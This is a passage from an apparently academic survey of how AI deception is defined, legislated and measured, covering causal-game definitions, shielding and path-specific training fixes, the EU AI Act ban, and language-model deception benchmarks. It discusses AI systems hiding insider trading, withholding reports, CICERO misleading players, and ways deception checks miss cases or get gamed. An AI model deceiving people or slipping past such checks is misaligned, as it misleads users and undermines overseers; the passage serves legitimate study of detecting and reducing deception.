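The 2023 definition of deception still uses the older rule, by which an agent intends the best possible outcome of a variable it influences. By both tests, the weak garrison intends the army's inaction, because inaction is the best outcome available and bluffing achieves it while honesty would not. By the 2024 test, however, a strong garrison does not intend the army's inaction, because the army would have left it alone under the honest policy too.

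The two tests give different verdicts in the game's other equilibrium, where both types retreat and the army attacks only a garrison that defends. Always retreating earns the garrison 2.1, honesty would earn 1.2, and honesty without any risk of attack would earn 3.0. By the older test, the garrison intends the army's inaction whether the garrison is strong or weak. The army wrongly believes a weak garrison is strong, and the garrison has no belief about its own strength because it would retreat in any case. A weak garrison therefore counts as a deceiver for doing what it prefers. By the newer 2024 test, only a strong garrison intends the army's inaction. A weak one does not deceive, because it would also have retreated under the honest policy and gained just as much. This is a good reason to use the newer test in the 2023 definition.

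The reference set matters here too. Suppose we compared the bluff only with always retreating. Even if the army were guaranteed never to attack, always retreating would earn just 2.1, because strong garrisons dislike retreating. That is less than bluffing earns, so condition 1 would fail. Sahbane and colleagues chose the comparison that makes sense for deception, but nothing in the test requires that choice.

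### Garbled messages and honest mistakes

The intention condition is meant to exclude accidents in transmission, such as the garbled message between submarines. If the mines lie to the east and the garbled message sends the second submarine east, conditions 2 and 3 hold, but Ward and colleagues do not count this as deception because the sender did not intend the false belief.

Condition 1 mentions a decision and no belief, so the explanation has to be based on the decision. The sender wanted the other submarine to steer west. Guaranteeing that it steered into the mines would not make any other message as good as the honest one, so by the 2024 test the sender did not intend the course that it took. The older rule gives this result only if we apply it after the sender has seen where the mines are. If we apply it to the sender's whole policy, and the mines are equally likely to be on either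 side, then fixing the course at "east" and fixing it at "west" are tied for best on average, and the sender would count as intending both.

Condition 3 excludes sincere errors like the tennis umpire's, because he believes his own call. Ward and colleagues hold that he intends the player to accept the call, so they rely on condition 3 to keep it from counting as deception. Condition 3 may be unnecessary here under the 2024 test. If the umpire cares only about accuracy, the player's acceptance of a wrong call does not serve his goal, so he does not intend it.

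Condition 3 is needed for mistakes that benefit the person who makes them, like Mary's. She would not have shown John her phone if he had already stopped mocking her, so she intends his decision to stop, and he ends up with a false belief. Whether she deceives him then depends on what she would have done if she had seen that it was Monday. If she would have admitted her mistake, she believes that it is Tuesday and does not deceive him, which is the verdict Thormann wanted. But if she cares so much about the mockery that she would have shown him the phone anyway, the belief test implies that she has no belief about what day it is. Her sincere mistake then counts as deception because she would have been willing to lie.

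The intention condition rules out deception by the weak garrison that has miscounted its soldiers. That garrison would go on defending even if the army could never attack, so it does not intend the army's inaction and does not deceive. The condition does not rule out deception by Mary, because she did aim to stop the mockery.

### Intending a decision and intending a belief

The standard definition requires S to intend T's false belief, whereas condition 1 requires S to intend only what T does. This may seem to make no difference, given how Ward and colleagues define belief. When the garrison is weak, the army's "belief" consists mostly of its holding off, along with the fact that it would have attacked if it had known the garrison was weak. Anyone who intends the army to hold off in those circumstances would therefore seem to intend the belief as well.

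The inference is not always safe. In *Hyperintensional Intention*, Khaitovich and Özgün (2025) argue that someone can intend one thing, know that it is equivalent to another, and not intend the other. Their example is a citizen who pays her taxes to stay out of trouble in a country where the monarch always spends tax money on official ceremonies. She knows that her taxes are paid if and only if her money goes on ceremonies, but she does not intend to fund ceremonies. They explain that she controls whether she pays but cannot stop the monarch from spending the money that way. They also think that the inference should hold when an agent controls both things and understands how they are related. A weak garrison does control whether the army finds out the truth, since retreating would reveal it, so their argument does not exempt the bluffer from the inference.

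A different legal test makes the bluffer's intention less certain. As *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* formulates it, people intend an effect if they would consider their action a failure without it. Bob's fire fails if the insurer refuses to pay but not if Alice's car survives, so the two tests agree about him. But suppose the army saw through the bluff and a flood kept it away. The garrison survived, as it set out to do, but whether it would think its action had failed depends on whether its aim is described as fooling the army or avoiding an attack.

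A modified war game shows that intentionally causing another agent's decision is not enough for deception, even when intention is judged by the tests of Ward and colleagues. Suppose the garrison is strong with probability 0.4, and instead of defending or retreating it can openly offer the army gold to hold off. The gold is worth 0.5 to each side, and strong and weak garrisons both make the offer. The army earns 0.9 on average by taking the gold (0.4 + 0.5) and 0.6 by attacking, so it takes the gold, whereas it would attack without the offer.

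Now suppose the garrison is weak, and let φ be "the garrison is strong".

1. The garrison intends the army's decision. It would keep its gold if the army were going to hold off anyway.
2. The army acts as it would if it had observed φ. If it had observed that φ was false it would have attacked, since attacking a weak garrison earns 1 and the gold is worth only 0.5. So by the belief test it falsely believes φ.
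3. The garrison would offer the gold whatever its strength, so by the test it does not believe φ.

Under the definition, the garrison's bribe counts as deceiving the army about the garrison's strength. Yet the garrison concealed nothing that the army would otherwise have found out, and the army still thinks the garrison is probably weak. The belief test is partly at fault, because it counts a reasonable gamble as a belief. Condition 1 is also at fault, because it does not require S to influence T's decision *through* T's beliefs.

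For this purpose, Ward and colleagues required in 2022 that S have an incentive to influence T's decision, and that the incentive disappear if T could observe the truth. They reasoned that influence which vanishes once T is informed must have worked through T's ignorance. This condition does not exclude the bribe either. An army that could see the garrison's strength would attack a weak garrison and spare a strong one whether or not it received the gold, so the incentive to offer the gold would disappear.

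It would work better to add a variable for the probability the army assigns to the garrison being strong. In the original war game, bluffing keeps that probability at 0.9, whereas an honest retreat would reduce it to zero. If it stayed at 0.9 when a weak garrison retreated, the army would hold off and honesty would be as good as bluffing, so the garrison intends to keep it there. In the bribery game, the probability is 0.4 whether or not the garrison offers gold. Fixing it at 0.4 would not make it safer to keep the gold, so the garrison does not intend to influence what the army thinks. The new variable separates the bluff from the bribe, but it puts a state of the target's mind into the graph, which the functional test for belief was supposed to make unnecessary.

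Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had found this kind of dependence on the choice of variables in a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, whoever pulls the lever intends the hit but not the death. If one variable covers both, they intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the single variable is appropriate for someone who cannot imagine the man surviving. By analogy, a model that merges what the army thinks with what it does suits a garrison that has never considered that the army might not act on what it thinks, though a human swindler usually has considered this possibility about a victim.

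Deceiving someone also doesn't require intending them to make a decision. Suppose a man on a train invents a heroic military career because he wants a stranger to admire him, and he doesn't care what the stranger does. This is deception by the standard definition, but it meets condition 1 only if we count admiring someone as a decision.

### Deceivers who do not care about the truth

Condition 3 keeps Carson's weaker wording, so it covers people like Michael, who had no opinion about whether the bridge was safe. In a case Mahon describes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reclusive rabbit lives in Evelyn's garden, and Alyce puts a fake one there to make sure Evelyn will believe she is seeing a rabbit, whether she sees the real one or the fake. Evelyn sees the fake and phones to say she is looking at a rabbit, but Alyce cannot know which one she is looking at. Some philosophers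 think Alyce has deceived her, though Mahon doesn't find this objection to the traditional definition compelling.

So indifference to the truth does not rule out deception, but in both of these cases the deceiver is trying to produce a particular belief. In the causal definition, any signaler whose action does not depend on φ automatically meets condition 3, so condition 1 must distinguish deceivers from other such signalers.

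*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* describes a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and does not admit it, which looks like a cover-up. But the coin flips don't depend on how the user would react, so the system does not intend the user's reaction and fails condition 1. The diamond-vault AI that Ward and colleagues discussed in 2022 also fails this condition. Nothing the operator does affects its reward, so the operator's wrong guess is a side effect.

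A harder case is a trading system that always tells its manager it has not used inside information, whether or not it has, because the manager then leaves its profits alone. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* proposes detecting deceit by checking whether a model prefers a false answer only when the falsehood protects its gains. The check would flag this system whether it was protecting its gains or mechanically repeating one sentence, since its denial is false exactly when it has something to hide. The paper also has a stricter standard, which requires the preference to change with the advantage of misleading. Similarly, the intention test checks whether the system would still deny using inside information if the manager were going to leave the profits alone anyway. If it would not, it is using the denial to protect its profits, and that the denial is sometimes true seems a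 poor defense. It is reasonable to call this deception, and doing so fits what people say about a salesman who assures every customer, without checking, that the car has never been in an accident.

The verdict is less plausible in another of the 2022 examples. An AI system in a nuclear command center can withhold an intelligence report that it has not read. There is a 0.4 probability that the report predicts an incoming attack. A human will launch a strike if the report predicts an attack, and will not launch without seeing it. The AI gets a reward of 1 if there is no launch and −1 if there is. It gets 1 if it withholds the report and an average of 0.2 (0.6 − 0.4) if it delivers it. If the human would not launch either way, delivering the report would also get it 1, so the AI counts as intending the human not to launch.

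The three conditions count this case as deception, although Ward and colleagues expected a definition based on honesty, rather than on truth, to exclude it because the AI does not know what it is hiding. Suppose the report predicts an attack. The human acts as though it did not, and would have launched after reading it, so by the test the human has a false belief. The AI would withhold the report whatever it predicted, so it has no belief about what the report predicts and therefore counts as deceiving the human. In fact the human still thinks there is a 40% chance of an attack and has merely been kept ignorant, like the reader whose newspaper is missing the page about the earthquake.

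One could try to exclude such cases by returning to the traditional requirement that S believe φ is false. Neither the AI with the unread report nor the trading system that always denies having used inside information would then count as deceptive. The liar in the number game still would, because its reports depend on the number it sees. But the weak garrison's bluff would no longer count as deception, because a garrison that always defends has, by the functional test, no belief that it is weak.

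## Using a functional definition as a rule in training and law

The causal definition of deception depends only on behavior, so a program can test for it and developers can apply it while an AI system is still learning. Sahbane and colleagues tried two ways to do this. One removes the system's reason to influence the target. The other lets the system search for profitable policies but rejects any that meets the three conditions for deception. Rules for the people who build and sell such systems also exist, and they differ in what they require about the target's mind.

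### Cutting the path from deceiver to target

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposed the first method. It is meant for things that are easy to exploit and hard to write a reward for, such as a person's political beliefs. In the paper's simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path.

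Farquhar and colleagues instead calculate the agent's score as though the person stayed on the path whatever the agent did. The agent then gains nothing by pushing the person, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent still takes the short way. It responds to where the person is but has no incentive to move them.

In the causal graph, this amounts to removing the arrow from the agent's action to the person's position. A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that reach the agent's reward along permitted paths. The designers must supply a value for the variable they cut off. They can use the value it would have had if the agent had followed some trusted policy, a rule of thumb for how it usually changes, or its current value.

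Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path in the graph runs from its decision, through that outcome, to its utility. If training removes every such path through the target's decision, the agent cannot intentionally cause that decision, so it cannot meet the first condition for deception.

In the war game, Sahbane and colleagues remove the arrow from the garrison's decision to the army's, so the garrison trains against an army that doesn't react to what it does. Whether that army always attacks or never does, the garrison earns 0.1 more by being honest than by always defending, so it learns to defend when strong and retreat when weak.

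The method fails in the number game. Sahbane and colleagues don't give the rewards, so suppose the signaler gets 1 for a correct bet but, in the 10% of cases where lying helps it, 2 for a bet that is one number too high. Always reporting honestly earns it an average of 1.0, and lying in those cases raises the average to 1.1. Once the arrow is removed, the target has to guess, and the signaler averages 0.4 whatever it reports. It learns nothing, because it could gain only by influencing the target. Sahbane and colleagues point out that the method would also stop an AI from teaching, persuading or coordinating with people.

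A developer could make a narrower cut. In a simulation of an article recommender, Farquhar and colleagues cut the path through users' preferences but left the system free to win users' loyalty with good recommendations. In the war game, the developer could cut only the path through the army's estimate of the garrison's strength, so that the garrison could still gain by openly offering gold. But the narrower cut would not help in the number game, where a report can affect the bet only by informing the target. It would also require the developer to model what the target thinks, which is unnecessary when cutting the path to the target's decision.

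### Harm without a motive

Removing an agent's reason to mislead doesn't stop it from misleading by accident. In the article simulation, users grow more interested in whatever topics they see. Cutting the path through their preferences made those preferences drift more slowly without noticeably reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. But the preferences drifted even when the system chose articles at random. Farquhar and colleagues call something stable if behavior that isn't aimed at it is unlikely to harm it. Their method is safe only for stable things, and they think stability is hard to prove.

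The honest result in the war game depends on a weak garrison preferring to retreat. If weak garrisons also preferred to defend, a garrison trained with the arrow removed would always defend, and the army would not attack a weak one, just as when the garrison was bluffing. The army would make the same mistake, but the definition does not count this as deception because the garrison doesn't intend to cause the army's decision.

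In the number game, Sahbane and colleagues record the agent that learned nothing as not deceptive. But if that agent reports at random and the target keeps trusting it, the target will lose two bets in three, whereas it would lose only one in ten against the liar.

### Checking every policy

The second method, shielding, uses a monitor that replaces unsafe choices with safe ones. Sahbane and colleagues apply it to whole policies during training.

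1. Start with a policy known to be safe, which serves as the reference.
2. Let the signaler play, and calculate which policy now looks best.
3. Check whether that policy is deceptive compared with the reference.
4. If it is not, make it the new reference. If it is, keep the old one.

The signaler then plays again. The deception check in step 3 tests the three conditions in every setting and rejects the policy if all three hold in any setting.

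In the war game, always defending passes when the garrison is strong, because φ ("the garrison is strong") is then true, but fails when it is weak. The number game has six settings, since there are three numbers and the signaler either can or cannot gain from a lie. Sahbane and colleagues report these results:

| Method | War game: deceptive? | War game: policy learned | Number game: deceptive? | Number game: policy learned |
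|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | yes | optimal | yes | optimal |
| Path-specific objective | no | best honest policy | no | worse than the best honest policy |
| Shielding | no | best honest policy | no | best honest policy |

Shielding does better because it lets the signaler influence the target honestly. With the payoffs assumed above, the signaler loses 0.1 of its earnings in the number game under shielding and 0.7 under the path-specific objective. These games are simple enough that one can work out the best policies by hand, and Sahbane and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept.

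### What gets past the check

The check searches every setting, so it catches all the deception that its definition covers in the game it is given. How useful this is depends on what the developer supplies.

The developer has to choose φ. If φ is "the number is 2", the check catches a signaler that sees 1 and reports 2. But a signaler that lies only when the number is 0 or 2 never makes the target falsely believe φ, so it passes and earns about 1.07. Running the check once for each number catches this signaler too. A chatbot, however, can mislead people about almost anything, so nobody can list every φ in advance.

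The developer also has to supply a safe reference policy, and some safe policies make the check useless. Suppose the developer starts with a policy under which the garrison always retreats. The army then attacks every time, so it never falsely believes that the garrison is strong. Now suppose the garrison proposes to bluff. A bluff does not count as intending the army's decision when the reference is always retreating, so the check approves the bluff, which becomes the new reference.

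The target's policy must also stay fixed. Sahbane and colleagues justify this by using games where lying so rarely benefits the signaler that the target does best to keep trusting it. A signaling policy that counts as non-deceptive with one target could still deceive another that responds differently.

The check also needs a causal model of the whole game, which for a chatbot would have to include how users react to what it writes. It also has to search every setting, and a game with 30 random yes-or-no inputs has more than a billion. Sahbane and colleagues suggest testing a random sample instead, but a sample can miss rare deception. If a policy deceives in one out of every 1,000 equally likely settings, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of missing the deception.

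Some errors come from the definition itself and would remain even if the developer got all of this right. The check allows a lie that affects none of the target's choices, because the belief test does not detect it, and it rejects an open bribe. A search of the preprint server arXiv for each method by name found no later work that scales up either one, though a wider search might.

### Acceptance as a threshold for research

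*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) proposes a rule for researchers who study deceptive systems, often by building them. It sorts their research into four risk levels, modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. The first level requires only standard practices such as ethics approval and documentation. From the third level up, anyone who creates a deceptive capability must also develop ways to detect and mitigate it. The fourth level also requires external security audits and notice to a regulator.

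The framework applies only to systems that meet the three-part definition from Ward's group, which Starace and colleagues reword. In their version, the target T must accept the proposition φ rather than believe it, and the system S must not act as though φ is true. Acceptance means "acting as though a proposition is true, not possessing a mental belief".

This wording is convenient when it is unclear whether the target has a mind. Two of the paper's authors had built a game character that works out what a player wants and then steers the player toward something else. It mostly used true statements, and 95.8% of its deception was misdirection rather than fabrication. The players were language models given 36 different profiles. Starace and colleagues could place this work at level 2 without deciding whether a language model believes anything.

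But the rewording changes whether some cases count as deception. An appendix explains the last condition by adding that the algorithm's behavior "would differ if φ were actually true". A weak garrison that defends as a bluff would also have defended if it had been strong, so on this reading it does not deceive the army. Yet this is the standard example of deception under the original definition. A trading system that denies using inside information whether or not it has done so would not count as deceptive either. A researcher who trained a system that behaves like either of these could argue that no safeguards apply.

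The paper's treatment of intention is also a problem. Starace and colleagues judge intention by the algorithm's design, so an outcome is intentional if it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. They add that algorithms have no borderline cases such as ignorance, because the developer decides what the algorithm operates on. This is plausible for a hand-written program, but much less so for a model that learns from data.

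Starace and colleagues count CICERO, the *Diplomacy* player, as deceptive because it led its 82 human opponents to accept that it was human and that its plans were friendly when they were not. They also say that deception was not the design goal, although one could argue that CICERO was designed to mislead opponents about its plans, because it had a filter that blocked messages revealing a hostile one. If deception was not the goal, it is hard to see how CICERO meets their test for intention.

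### The European ban on deceptive techniques

Starace and colleagues offer their framework for voluntary use, to fill a gap in the law. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) excludes AI systems that people develop and use solely for scientific research. For most other systems, Article 5(1)(a) prohibits certain kinds of manipulation and deception. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the first draft covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament's amendments sought to add manipulative and deceptive ones. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

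1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behavior. They do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
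4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 2026 amendments to Article 5 added bans on AI-generated sexual material but did not change this rule's wording, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Prohibited AI Practices*.

The Act does not define "deceptive techniques". The Commission takes them to involve presenting false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people and influencing them in ways that undermine their autonomy, but it does not explain what deceiving is. In a footnote, it cites work by Park's and Ward's groups only for the point that AI systems may learn to deceive because it improves their performance, and it adopts neither group's definition.

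Unlike the causal definition, the ban does not require intent, since the effect is enough. If an authority wants to show an objective, the Commission accepts that the objective may be the system's own, even if no human shares it. The test for intention that Sahbane and colleagues use could provide evidence of such an objective, though the guidelines do not mention the test.

The ban also separates deception from error differently from the causal definition, which depends on whether S believes φ. The Commission says that a system which incidentally produces false information may fall outside the ban, particularly if its provider has warned users, built in safeguards, and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health and elections. The distinction therefore depends on how careful the provider was. The model that sincerely reports a seahorse emoji and the model that invents a citation would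 get the same treatment, whatever either of them represents as true.

Article 5(1)(a) refers to behavior, decisions and the ability to make an informed decision, but not to the target's beliefs. The Commission interprets an informed decision as requiring "understanding and knowledge of the relevant information", including the options and their risks. Most philosophers think that knowing something involves believing it, so the law still seems to depend on people having beliefs, and it is unclear what the ban protects if they have none. The Commission's guidelines also refer to "false beliefs" and distorted "belief-formation" in explaining how these techniques do harm.

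The requirement about informed decisions usefully excludes some cases that the causal definition counts as deception. Suppose a dealer's chatbot openly offers a discount on a car that nobody has inspected. The buyer thinks the car is probably faulty but takes the gamble at the lower price, and it turns out to be faulty. The causal definition counts this as deception, just as it did the bribe in the garrison example. The discount doesn't violate Article 5(1)(a), because it changed the buyer's decision without making him any less able to judge the car.

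The requirement of significant harm makes the ban much narrower than any of the definitions of deception. The ban would not cover CICERO's broken promises, because the only harm to people was losing a board game, but it could cover a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to obtain money. Like the functional test, the ban excludes a false belief that leads to no decision, no matter how many people hold it.

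Authorities usually do not have to establish what a particular victim thought. In its guidelines, the Commission follows consumer law and tells them to ask whether a technique is likely to impair the decisions of an "average" individual in the group it affects. They may consider specific people when, for example, a system tailors its manipulation to each user. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. About a year after the prohibitions took effect in February 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action to enforce them.

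## Measuring deceiver and target in language model experiments

Nobody has a full causal model of a conversation with a chatbot, so researchers applying the definitions to language models usually compare replies to related prompts. They change a sentence, or ask about the same thing in another way, and see whether and how the answer changes.

### An ambulance and a banana

The behavioral test for intention checks whether an agent changes its policy once an outcome is guaranteed. In a conversation, adding a sentence can guarantee the outcome. Ward and colleagues tried this on OpenAI's GPT-4 in the paper that introduced the test. A user writes that they think they are having a heart attack and asks whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 tells them to get emergency help and not to treat themselves. If the user adds that an ambulance is already on the way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin. By this test,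 GPT-4 intended its first reply to get the user to seek help.

In another conversation, the researchers gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user's question already mentioned a banana, GPT-4 just agreed that this was a good choice, but if it mentioned an apple, GPT-4 kept hinting. The apple control shows that GPT-4 was not merely reacting to the name of a fruit. The test also detects outcomes intended as means to a goal. When the researchers said that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first tried to make the user say "monkey", then "banana".

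These are single conversations that illustrate the test, so they don't show how often GPT-4 behaves this way. The test can also give the wrong result. The added sentence is meant to fix one outcome and change nothing else, but it may affect the reply in another way. For example, it may reveal what a request was about, so that a model trained to refuse such requests now refuses. The test would then count the outcome as intended, when the model had only failed to recognize it, much as Louis failed to recognize the pedestrian as his uncle. Ward and colleagues also consider the possibility that the model understood the request all along, and that the new wording changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. The replies alone don't show which explanation is right.

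### Intention by multiple choice

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) turned the test into a benchmark in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*. They define a character trait as a score calculated only from a model's inputs and outputs, such as the percentage of questions it answers truthfully. A model has the trait consistently if the score varies little between samples of questions.

GPT-4 wrote the 669 multiple-choice questions used to measure whether a model intends to be helpful or harmless. Each has two good replies, one neutral reply and two bad ones. In one question, a user is struggling to save money. If the model recommends making a budget, it gets the question again with the added information that the user has already made one. The model counts as having intended the good outcome if it then switches to the other good reply or the neutral one.

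| Model | Intends to help, no examples in prompt | Intends to help, two examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | 3% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 97% |
| Llama 2 7B | 12% | 17% |
| Llama 2 70B | 35% | 86% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85% | 96% |

A model that chose at random would score 16%, since it would have a two-in-five chance of a good first reply and the same chance of an acceptable second one. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than that until the researchers put two worked examples in its prompt. Two examples are unlikely to have given it an intention to help people. Each example went through both stages of the test, so the prompt demonstrated the behavior that the test treats as evidence of intention. A low score may therefore mean only that a model has not understood the task, and Ward and colleagues attribute the smallest models' low scores to weak reasoning.

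In a second set of 915 scenarios, which is closer to deception, a slightly unethical step would serve the model's goal. For example, the model has to help a user get a better job, but the user's boss holds the only suitable one. The model can advise the user to talk about their ambitions or to spread rumors about the boss. It counts as intending the unethical outcome if it recommends the rumors here but gives the innocent advice when the boss is not in the way. GPT-3.5 Turbo did this in 38% of scenarios, the three Claude 3 models in about 30% and GPT-4 in 27%. Choosing at random would give 25%. The researchers concluded that none of the models consistently intended unethical means. They suspect GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo because it was less tolerant of unethical behavior, not because it reasoned worse, but the score does not separate these two explanations.

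All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The method is also still limited, because multiple-choice questions leave out most of what a model could say and GPT-4 was answering questions it had written.

### Belief as an answer to a question

The same study uses a simpler measure for belief, taken from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. It counts a model as believing a proposition if the model consistently affirms that proposition when asked. The researchers gave models sets of three statements, such as "birds have wings", "a blackbird is a bird" and "blackbirds have wings". They first removed 593 of the 1,289 sets, partly because the data contained wrong labels, such as "never true" for "a flower is a plant". On the remaining sets, Anthropic's Claude Instant 1.2 answered correctly 91.1% of the time. When it accepted the first two statements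 in a set, it accepted the third 88.6% of the time. The figures for GPT-4 were 89.9% and 84.7%, so it rejected the conclusion in about 15% of the cases where it accepted both premises.

Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that models can have fairly consistent beliefs, at least about simple subjects such as blackbirds. Another of their experiments suggests that these beliefs are less stable. When they filled the earlier part of a conversation with enough false answers, GPT-4 answered new questions less truthfully. This is more naturally described as continuing a pattern than as changing its mind about a range of unrelated subjects, but it counts as a change of mind if a belief is whatever a model says when asked.

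This measure of belief differs from the functional test in the causal games, and it cannot detect lying. If whatever a model says counts as its belief, then it can never say something it doesn't believe, and the third condition for deception can never hold. The character-trait study avoids this problem because it measures belief and intention on separate sets of questions and does not test whether a model has deceived anyone. Testing for deception would require separate measures of what the same model says and what it believes.

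### Easy questions and hard ones

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) takes two measurements by asking the model two questions. In its example, a model correctly names Intel as the maker of the first commercial microprocessor, but names AMD when the user says they are loyal to AMD. A mistaken model would say AMD both times.

The researchers give the model a list of who can contact whom in a group of invented people, tell it that contact can be passed along a chain, and ask whether one person can reach another. They treat its answer to an easy question about a few people as its belief, and its answer to a harder question about more people as what it expresses. A "deceptive behavior score" measures how often the model gets the hard question wrong and the related easy one right. A "deceptive intention score" measures whether it favors one kind of answer. Suppose it is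 right 90% of the time when the chain is complete and 45% of the time when a link is missing. The ratio is 2, and the score is its natural logarithm, about 0.69. A model with no preference would score zero. The researchers also ask each question in reverse so that a habit of saying "yes" cancels out.

Wu and colleagues tested 16 models. For most of them, the two scores rose together as the questions got harder, and larger models did not always score lower. They acknowledge that neither score is enough by itself, since a model may contradict itself because it is guessing, or favor one answer because it is systematically mistaken. They treat high values of both as strong evidence of deception.

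A model could also score high on both measures through an ordinary mistake, without any deception. Suppose it overlooks missing links in long chains of contacts. It will do well on complete chains and badly on broken ones, which gives it a high intention score. If it then detects the missing link when asked only about the two people on either side of the gap, it also gets a high behavior score. Wu and colleagues draw on research on human liars for the idea that simple questions reveal what someone really believes, but simple questions are also easier to answer correctly. Neither score involves a target, so a model could score high without misleading anyone.

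### What the buyer comes to believe

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the target instead. In one of its four tasks, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. The house has a garage and a basement, but it is not big, has no backyard and is not in a quiet neighborhood. Only the seller knows all this. In the other tasks, a nutritionist advises a patient, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two players divide books, hats and balls between them.

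The buyer and seller are both language models, and the buyer's prompt gives it no reason to suspect the seller. To measure the buyer's beliefs about each feature, the researchers ask a separate language model, rather than the buyer itself, what the buyer believes. They give this model the conversation so far and the buyer's private information.

Their main measure, "belief misalignment", is how much the sum of the gaps between the buyer's beliefs and the truth grows over the conversation, divided by the number of things the seller said. They compare it with older measures, including the share of the seller's statements that a judging model labels false, and "deceptive regret", the average amount by which each statement changes the buyer's beliefs in either direction.

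Suppose the buyer starts at 50% on all five features and moves to 90% on anything the seller asserts. The total gap starts at 2.5. If the seller says that the house is big and then that the neighborhood is quiet, the gap grows to 3.3, and misalignment is 0.8 divided by 2, or 0.4. Three sellers would score as follows before rescaling.

| What the seller asserts | Share of statements that are false | Deceptive regret | Belief misalignment |
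|---|---|---|---|
| Big, quiet | 100% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Garage, basement | 0% | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Big, quiet, garage, basement | 50% | 0.4 | 0 |

Regret is the same for the liar and the honest seller, which is why Abdulhai and colleagues wanted a measure tied to the truth. But the last row shows a weakness in their measure. The third seller told the same two lies as the first, but two truths about other things canceled them out. Tarsney's definition applies to each statement separately, so both lies count as deceptive. Small talk also lowers the misalignment score. If the first seller had added eight remarks about the weather to the same two lies, it would have fallen from 0.4 to 0.08.

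The measure could in principle handle true statements that mislead. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a seller who truthfully says a house has many bathrooms, which leads the buyer to assume it has many bedrooms. A lie can also leave a buyer better informed. If a small house has many bedrooms, a seller who calls it big may move the buyer closer to the truth about the feature they care about most. The experiments exclude such cases by treating the features as independent.

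Unlike the functional test, this measure also counts false beliefs that don't change a decision. The difference matters in the house task because the buyer and seller reached agreement in only 19% of conversations, so a seller could often have misled a buyer who still did not agree.

### How people rated the conversations

To see which measure comes closest to ordinary judgment, Abdulhai and colleagues had 20 people read 60 of the conversations, 15 from each task, and rate how deceptive each one was from 1 to 5. The correlation with these ratings was 0.788 for belief misalignment, 0.738 for regret, 0.672 for a count of statements that the judging model called deceptive, and 0.609 for the count of falsehoods.

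The lead over regret is not very secure, because with only 60 conversations the margin of error around 0.788 runs from roughly 0.67 to 0.87. Regret's strong result is also odd, since regret does not distinguish informing someone from misleading them. Perhaps most of the large changes of belief in these conversations were in the wrong direction. The raters judged how deceptive a seller was as onlookers rather than as buyers, and nobody measured what they came to believe about the house. The study therefore supports the measure as a stand-in for people's judgments of deceptiveness, but does not show whether the model's estimates match what a human buyer would have believed.

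Abdulhai and colleagues estimate that models deceived in about 26% of turns without being instructed to. Training models to follow instructions and please human raters cut misalignment in the nutrition task from 0.44 to 0.13 for the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models, but raised it in the house task from 0.20 to 0.67 for the larger one. These scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and are not percentages of lies. The researchers think that such training discourages misinformation in tasks that reward accuracy, but can make models more deceptive when misleading the other side helps them succeed.

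They then used the measure as a training signal, training the smaller Llama model to play the seller with a penalty for belief misalignment. Its belief misalignment score in the house task was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-trained version, a reported reduction of 77.6%. Its task reward was also about a quarter lower, at 0.40 against 0.53, although they do not consider this a significant sacrifice. Another method, training the model on a filtered set of conversations, kept the reward at 0.52 and reduced misalignment to 0.25.

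A low score doesn't show that the seller became candid, because a seller who says nothing about the noise leaves the buyer's belief unchanged and adds nothing to the score. The researchers also trained and tested the seller with the same measure, so the seller could have lowered its score by finding wording that the belief-estimating model misreads. Having people rate the trained seller's conversations would help rule this out.

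### Beliefs that change with the prompt

Critics have focused on the deceiver. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) want to detect strategic deception, where a system misleads someone in order to affect what that person thinks. Testing a detector requires some examples that are definitely deceptive and others that are definitely honest. They argue that researchers don't yet have these, because labeling an example requires saying what the model believed and wanted.

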